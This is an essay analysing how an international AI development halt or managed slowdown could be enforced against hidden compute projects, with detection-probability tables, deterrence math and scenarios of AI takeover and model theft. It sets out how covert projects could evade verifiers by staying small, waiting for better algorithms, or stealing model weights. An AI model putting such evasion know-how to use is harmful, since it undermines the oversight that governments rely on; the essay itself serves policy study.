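Intelligence agencies would have little to look for in a secret state project that ran only small experiments. Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100s "small enough to be effectively undetectable" and considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. Inspectors with a warrant might find notes and experiment records, because researchers usually have to write things down, but they would first need to know where to search.

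Fewer people could report a lone researcher than a team, and some lone researchers will never attract attention. Police could catch others with sting operations, for example by posing as a covert project that was hiring. If a researcher was caught only after publishing, the results would already be public, and inspectors could not make them secret again.

This matters most if AGI needs a new idea more than a large cluster. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from people who experiment with toy models and share their results. He thinks tens of thousands of groups might then be able to train a superintelligence. The evidence about transformers can't rule this out, because it covers improvements to only one family of methods. If Byrnes is right, monitoring large data centres would do little to prevent AGI, and a halt would depend almost entirely on the much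 weaker checks on individual researchers.

### When AI systems do the research

A model that can do research is harder to track than a scientist, whom inspectors can interview and whose disappearance they can notice. The model is a file, and the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Training creates many copies on different chips, and the owner could have moved one elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

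Copies of an AI model that run on known chips are easier to monitor lawfully than people are. AI companies already scan requests to their models for signs of misuse, and Scher suggests also scanning for AI research, or letting chips run only approved models. Neither measure would cover a model on a hidden computer. Users could also disguise their requests, and a company would struggle to prove to foreign inspectors that it was scanning everything.

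It would be safer to prevent such models from being built. One of Scher's examples would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research. It may already be too late for this. METR found that AI had probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, and there are signs of a similar change at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed a piece of work that would normally take very high effort, up from about 2% a year earlier.

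A project with a fixed number of chips might even be able to speed up its own research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a mathematical model of research by people and AI systems. Progress in the model keeps accelerating, without more chips or people, only if two returns are both above 1:

r_E = λη ÷ β

r_C = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency return, r_E, measures how much more AI labour the same chips supply as technology improves. The capability return, r_C, measures how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. In the formulas, η and μ are the strengths of those two effects, and β is how fast new ideas get harder to find. A lower λ means researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. A lower σ means progress on some tasks does less to make up for delays on others.

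Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07 and a capability return of 3.45, both with wide margins of error. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share ranged from zero when efficiency improved slowest to 85% when it improved fastest, so this result also depends on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress.

The calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, which a covert project would probably be short of. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes the opposite, that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic progress. In that case, a million AI researchers without more chips would achieve no more than a few people. The truth is probably in between, since better researchers should at least choose better experiments. Epoch AI adds that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results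 could hold back even millions of AI researchers.

### Deciding what to forbid

A ban on research has to specify what researchers may not study. FlashAttention, one of the innovations Barnett catalogued, is a faster way to do a standard calculation. It makes existing models cheaper to run, which MIRI's draft would allow, but it also makes new ones cheaper to train. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into popular products. Banning everything that might improve AI would stop a lot of safety work, but if safety work were exempt, companies would have a reason to relabel their research as safety work.

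Data is just as hard to regulate. Better data accounted for most of the gains that Patel and Han measured, but a law can hardly forbid people to choose better texts. Scher mentions limits on how much AI-generated data developers may use, or on the subjects it covers. To enforce such limits, inspectors would need to tell reliably which data a model was trained on, and the methods for doing so are not ready.

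Researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to, so even honest ones could break the rules by accident. Registering plans would help, because researchers could find out whether a project was allowed before starting it. It would also let officials delay or block a project before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

The strongest controls would be very intrusive. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure rooms where personal phones are not allowed. Some employees of intelligence agencies and defence contractors accept similar conditions, but they chose those jobs. A research ban could impose them on thousands of people in universities and private companies who had done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An official could, for instance, try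 to stop an embarrassing paper by claiming that it contained a forbidden method. Scher also warns that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the powers badly.

Some of the checks carry much less risk. A whistleblower channel gives the government no new power to search anyone, and a review of code for very large training runs would affect only a few organisations. Plan A would avoid most of the policing by leaving research public. It would steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy even after publication, such as huge collections of practice tasks. But someone might still publish a method that works on a small cluster.

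## How far a hidden project could get before it was stopped

A hidden project has to build a dangerous AI before someone finds and stops it. With half a million chips, it might match today's best models in a couple of months, but with 10,000 it might need years. Better training methods would shorten both periods.

### A worked illustration

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the project wants a model that would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. This is a little beyond the present frontier. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for four to six months, and each chip was about as fast as an H100, the run took roughly 4–6 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, training would take this long:

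| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |

If verifiers have a chance p of finding the project in any one year, their chance of finding it within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

If the chance of detection is 20% per year, the smallest project has an 83% chance of being found before its eight-year run ends, but the largest has less than a 4% chance of being found during its 58 days. MIRI's guess at how many chips would escape its treaty covers this whole range of project sizes.

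A large project would probably have a higher p, because it needs more power and more people. It would also last much longer than 58 days. If its sponsor spent two years collecting chips, preparing sites and running experiments, a 20% chance of detection each year would give verifiers a 36% chance of finding it before the main run began. After that, there would be little time to stop it.

Better algorithms help small projects most. A project with 10,000 chips does best to wait for better methods and then train. If methods improve r-fold a year and the run would take D years today, a project that waits w years needs a total of

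T = w + D ÷ r^w

The next table shows the shortest total time for each rate of progress and the chance that verifiers find the project by then. The rates include the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small training runs, and the threefold and tenfold estimates for the whole field.

| Yearly saving | Best wait | Total time | Found if p is 5% | Found if p is 20% | Found if p is 50% |
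|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.9 years | 33% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 1.57-fold | 2.8 years | 5.0 years | 23% | 68% | 97% |
| 3-fold | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 14% | 47% | 86% |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 8% | 31% | 69% |

If better methods made a hidden project three times as efficient each year, verifiers who started with a 20% yearly chance of detecting it would have to raise that chance to about 46% to compensate. Slowing the spread of those methods could therefore help as much as a large improvement in detection.

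Chips also wear out, which helps the verifiers. One commenter on *AI 2040* thought most would break after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, 10,000 H100-equivalents would supply at most about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Without better methods, the project would not reach 10^27 however long it stayed hidden.

The detection formula probably overstates the chance of discovery over long periods. It uses the same yearly chance for a project's tenth year as for its first, but the projects that survive that long will tend to be the well-hidden ones. Suppose half of all hidden projects have a 40% chance of exposure each year and the other half have none. The average is 20% at the start, so the formula gives an 89% chance of discovery within ten years, but verifiers would find only about half of the projects in that time.

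AGI may also require far more than 10^27 FLOP. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* noted that the leading company in AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to create its superintelligence. Half a million H100-equivalents would take more than six years to perform that much computation. But the figure comes from a fictional scenario, and nobody knows how much compute would actually be needed.

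### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project has done the most detailed public analysis of a covert project. In one branch of *AI 2040*, China signs Plan A and secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had already taken more than that into China, so the assumption is not extreme.

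According to one reader's summary of the branch, the covert project would reach the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. These dates fit the figure of more than a decade that Astral Codex Ten reports.

In the project's scenario of an unrestricted race, superintelligence arrives in early 2031, only about a year after Plan A slows AI development. The reader was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years to do that one year's work, especially if it could read everyone else's published research.

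A member of the team answered that the covert project has very little compute, which is a key driver of progress. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

We can check roughly whether this explains the delay. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast. Suppose the winner of the race would have had a quarter of the world's research compute, or 25 million H100-equivalents. The covert project has a fiftieth of that, so by the same rule it would need about 15 years to do what the winner would have done in one. This is close to the 14-year delay from 2030 to 2044.

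The check also suggests that the estimate is fragile. If ten times the compute made progress only three times as fast, the covert project would need six or seven years. It would need about seven if it had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which was once the team's median estimate. This calculation is cruder than the team's own model, but either change reduces the estimate from "more than a decade" to less than ten years.

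### What leaks to the hidden project

The estimate also depends on how much the covert project learns from others. It could copy whatever legal developers published under Plan A, so the plan would have those developers make most of their progress with larger training runs. The AI Futures Project expects companies to invest less in finding new algorithms once they have to share them with competitors.

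Critics doubted that this would slow research enough, since a company could still profit from being first to use its own discovery. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought regulators could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. At half the pace, a tenfold yearly saving would still be about threefold. In the illustration above, the slower pace would delay a project with 10,000 chips by little more than a year.

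The same commenter imagined how regulation might fail. An Indian company uses a new training method and publishes too little for others to check it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to deal with. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a model that seems only slightly better. A covert project could adopt the method in the meantime.

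Secrecy would reduce this kind of leak but make theft more valuable. RAND warns that stolen or leaked algorithms could save a rival years of work. A halt that banned the research would leave fewer new methods to publish or steal, though the covert project could still steal whatever the companies had kept secret before the halt.

Another reader asked what would happen if the covert project found a design that worked more like a human brain. By some estimates the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as one H100, so half a million chips might be plenty. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than frontier systems have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. This is reasonable for the next few years but less reassuring the longer a halt has to last.

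The team, which calls its modelling a best guess, is fairly confident that the United States would detect a covert project of this size, and very confident that it would do so by 2040. The second judgement relies on lie detectors and ways of monitoring AI systems that do not yet exist.

### Full halt or managed slowdown

Under Plan A, a managed slowdown, legal developers build AI that matches top human experts in 2035, about eight years before the hidden project does. Defenders would have better AI than the hidden project for most of that time, and could use it to search for such projects and protect computer networks. Under a full halt, a hidden project would take the lead with its first real improvement.

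Plan S, the AI Futures Project's name for a full halt, would ban research into better algorithms but let people keep using existing models (Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). In the scenario, covert projects appear in many places, but progress is at least ten times slower than before.

One member of the project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a large one under Plan S. By 2040, a hidden project might have made its training 10 or even 100 times as efficient, so its 100,000 chips would achieve as much as one to ten million once could have. It might then be a few years from automating AI research while everyone else still had models from 2030. The same person said it was not obvious which plan would cope better with covert projects.

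A critic of Plan A was less worried about covert projects under a full halt, and proposed also destroying the chip factories, the machines that equip them and many of the existing chips. The critic put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and expected governments that had destroyed their own chip industry to bomb the project. The critic thought a covert AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could help its owner seize a small part of the enormous legal data centres and robot factories. Without these, the owner would have to build that industry first, and other countries would notice.

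So a managed slowdown makes it harder to get ahead of everyone else, but a cheater who does get ahead would have much more to take over. It also creates models worth stealing. A covert project that copied a legally developed expert-level model in 2035 would close its eight-year gap at once. Plan A would prevent this by making the data centres' outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten, and by having guards search people for storage drives. Under a full halt, the best models to steal would be those that existed when it began.

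Hamamoto reports that the people who wrote the scenario think a full halt might be better than Plan A and would be simpler for inexpert officials to run. They prefer Plan A because they expect a full halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime. One of them estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and 25% in a race, but their comparison has no such figure for a full halt. Their preference therefore depends on how long they think governments would keep to an agreement, and someone who expects one to last 50 years could use the same analysis to argue for a full halt.

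### A supervised project for comparison

A full halt would leave governments with little idea of what a cheater could have achieved. After ten years, nobody working legally would know what 100,000 chips could do with the best methods a secret team might have found. Under a managed slowdown, legal developers would provide some evidence, though mostly from much larger clusters.

To estimate how far a hidden project could get, international authorities could run the supervised "shadow" project that MIRI has discussed, giving a small team only as many chips as a cheater might have. If the team made rapid progress, governments could lower the compute thresholds, spend more on detection or respond sooner to weak evidence of cheating.

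The post's author sometimes sees this as a sensible security exercise, like paying friendly hackers to test a network, and sometimes as a plan to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the authorities might build a dangerous AI to keep up with a project that doesn't exist. The plan also raises a problem of consistency, because if international supervision could make such research safe, governments could supervise all AI development in the same way and would not need the halt. The author thinks such supervision would be safer than the present situation but would still leave too high a risk of losing control.

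The authorities could reduce the danger by stopping the team well short of a frontier model and estimating the rest from small experiments. This would make their estimate less reliable, since some methods work much better at large scale and others stop working. They would also have to guess how many chips the cheater had, and a large training run that would take years on 10,000 chips would take weeks on 500,000. And they would need to guard the results extremely well, because these would be among the most useful documents a covert project could steal.

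### What has to follow detection

After verifiers find a project, governments still have to stop it. In the illustration with 10,000 chips and a threefold yearly saving, verifiers with a 20% chance of finding the project each year have a 47% chance of finding it before it finishes. If governments then need a year to agree on a response and carry it out, verifiers have to find the project at least a year before it would finish, and the chance of stopping it in time falls to 34%.

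MIRI distinguishes two ways to deter a cheater. Deterrence by denial means convincing the cheater that the project will fail, for example because other countries will destroy its chips. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a penalty so severe that the attempt isn't worth the risk. A government that weighs only its own gains and losses will cheat if

(1 − d) × G > d × L

where d is the chance that others stop the project in time, G is the gain from success, and L is the loss if they do stop it. When d is 83%, a penalty about a fifth as large as the gain is enough to deter. When d is 47%, the penalty has to be larger than the gain. Trade sanctions might not come close if the government believes that superintelligence would let it dominate the world.

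MIRI's treaty would therefore go beyond sanctions. MIRI expects that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would threaten to destroy a country's AI infrastructure unless it accepted monitoring, even if that country might retaliate. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related idea in 2025, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Countries would deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any such project.

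Such threats are most credible against weak states and criminal groups. The United States and China are the most able to run a large covert project. Both have nuclear weapons, so either might doubt that the other would bomb its territory. Sabotage by hackers or agents is less likely to start a war, but it may only delay the project. An attacker also has to know where all the important chips are, and even if they are destroyed, a copy of the model might survive somewhere else. After Israel bombed the reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq hid its nuclear work better and put more effort into it.

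Plan A's threat to destroy data centres in third countries would avoid some of these problems, since no one would have to bomb China or the United States. But the threat applies only to declared data centres, so carrying it out would punish a cheater by taking away its legal compute while its covert project continued.

Deterrence matters less if governments are afraid of what they would be building. The critic who wanted to destroy the chip factories thought that if the world were frightened enough to agree to that, neither the United States nor China would attempt a covert project. Another commenter replied that fear would only lead governments to agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain by secretly going a little beyond it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Fear would probably strongly discourage governments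 from building a superintelligence, but less so from building something slightly better than a rival has.

### False accusations

Governments that act quickly on weak evidence will sometimes accuse an innocent country. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular country is cheating, and that the monitoring system raises an alarm about 80% of cheaters and 10% of honest countries. An alarm then means only a 47% chance that the country is cheating:

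(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

That is enough to justify an inspection, but not an air strike. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it had weapons programmes. Investigators later concluded that those programmes had ended years earlier.

Inspectors could clear up most false alarms if the accused country let them in. But a government might delay them either to hide a violation or to protect an unrelated military site. An agreement could set a short deadline for access and treat refusal as a violation. This would be hard on an honest government with legitimate secrets, but probably better than letting each side decide alone how much suspicion justifies an attack.

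The AI Futures Project's estimated range for how much compute China could divert assumes that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of cheating. The United States might still have worrying hints, such as missing chips or a defector's story that nobody can confirm. A cheater would try to keep the evidence weak enough that its rivals, though suspicious, could not agree to act.

### If the agreement collapses

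Agreements can also end without a secret project succeeding. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades but ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. What happens after an AI agreement collapses depends a good deal on how many chips exist by then.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson considers it a serious flaw in Plan A that an intelligence explosion would be faster the later the deal failed. Software progress would slow from about 2030, but the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Assuming that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would be 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year before the deal might take two weeks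 in 2033 and about a day in 2040, which is too short for much safety research.

Under Plan A, the response would be to destroy the data centres built since the deal was signed, if possible with kill switches that rivals control, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The destruction would have to be very thorough, because if compute had grown 10,000-fold by 2040 and 1% of it survived, the world would still have 100 times as much as when the deal began, and an intelligence explosion would still be 25 times as fast.

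A full halt that also stopped chip production would leave much less compute for a new race, though owners of existing chips could quickly return them to training unless the agreement had required the chips to be modified or destroyed. The critic who favoured destroying the factories estimated that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train frontier models again, which would give governments time to negotiate a new agreement. China's experience makes this fairly plausible. One commenter noted that China had been trying to make the most advanced chip-printing machines since about 2019, had a prototype in 2025 and hoped to produce working chips by 2028. Countries that had already built such factories might be quicker, especially if their engineers were still alive and had kept their notes.

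If the agreement collapsed, a minor covert project could also become decisive. Hamamoto reports that Plan A would eventually give China 20% of the world's compute. If China had that share of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, it would have 40 million legal ones, 80 times as many as the covert project. A government with better secret methods could move them to its legal data centres on the day the agreement ended, and it might choose that day itself. Its rivals would have only until the transfer was complete to use the kill switches.
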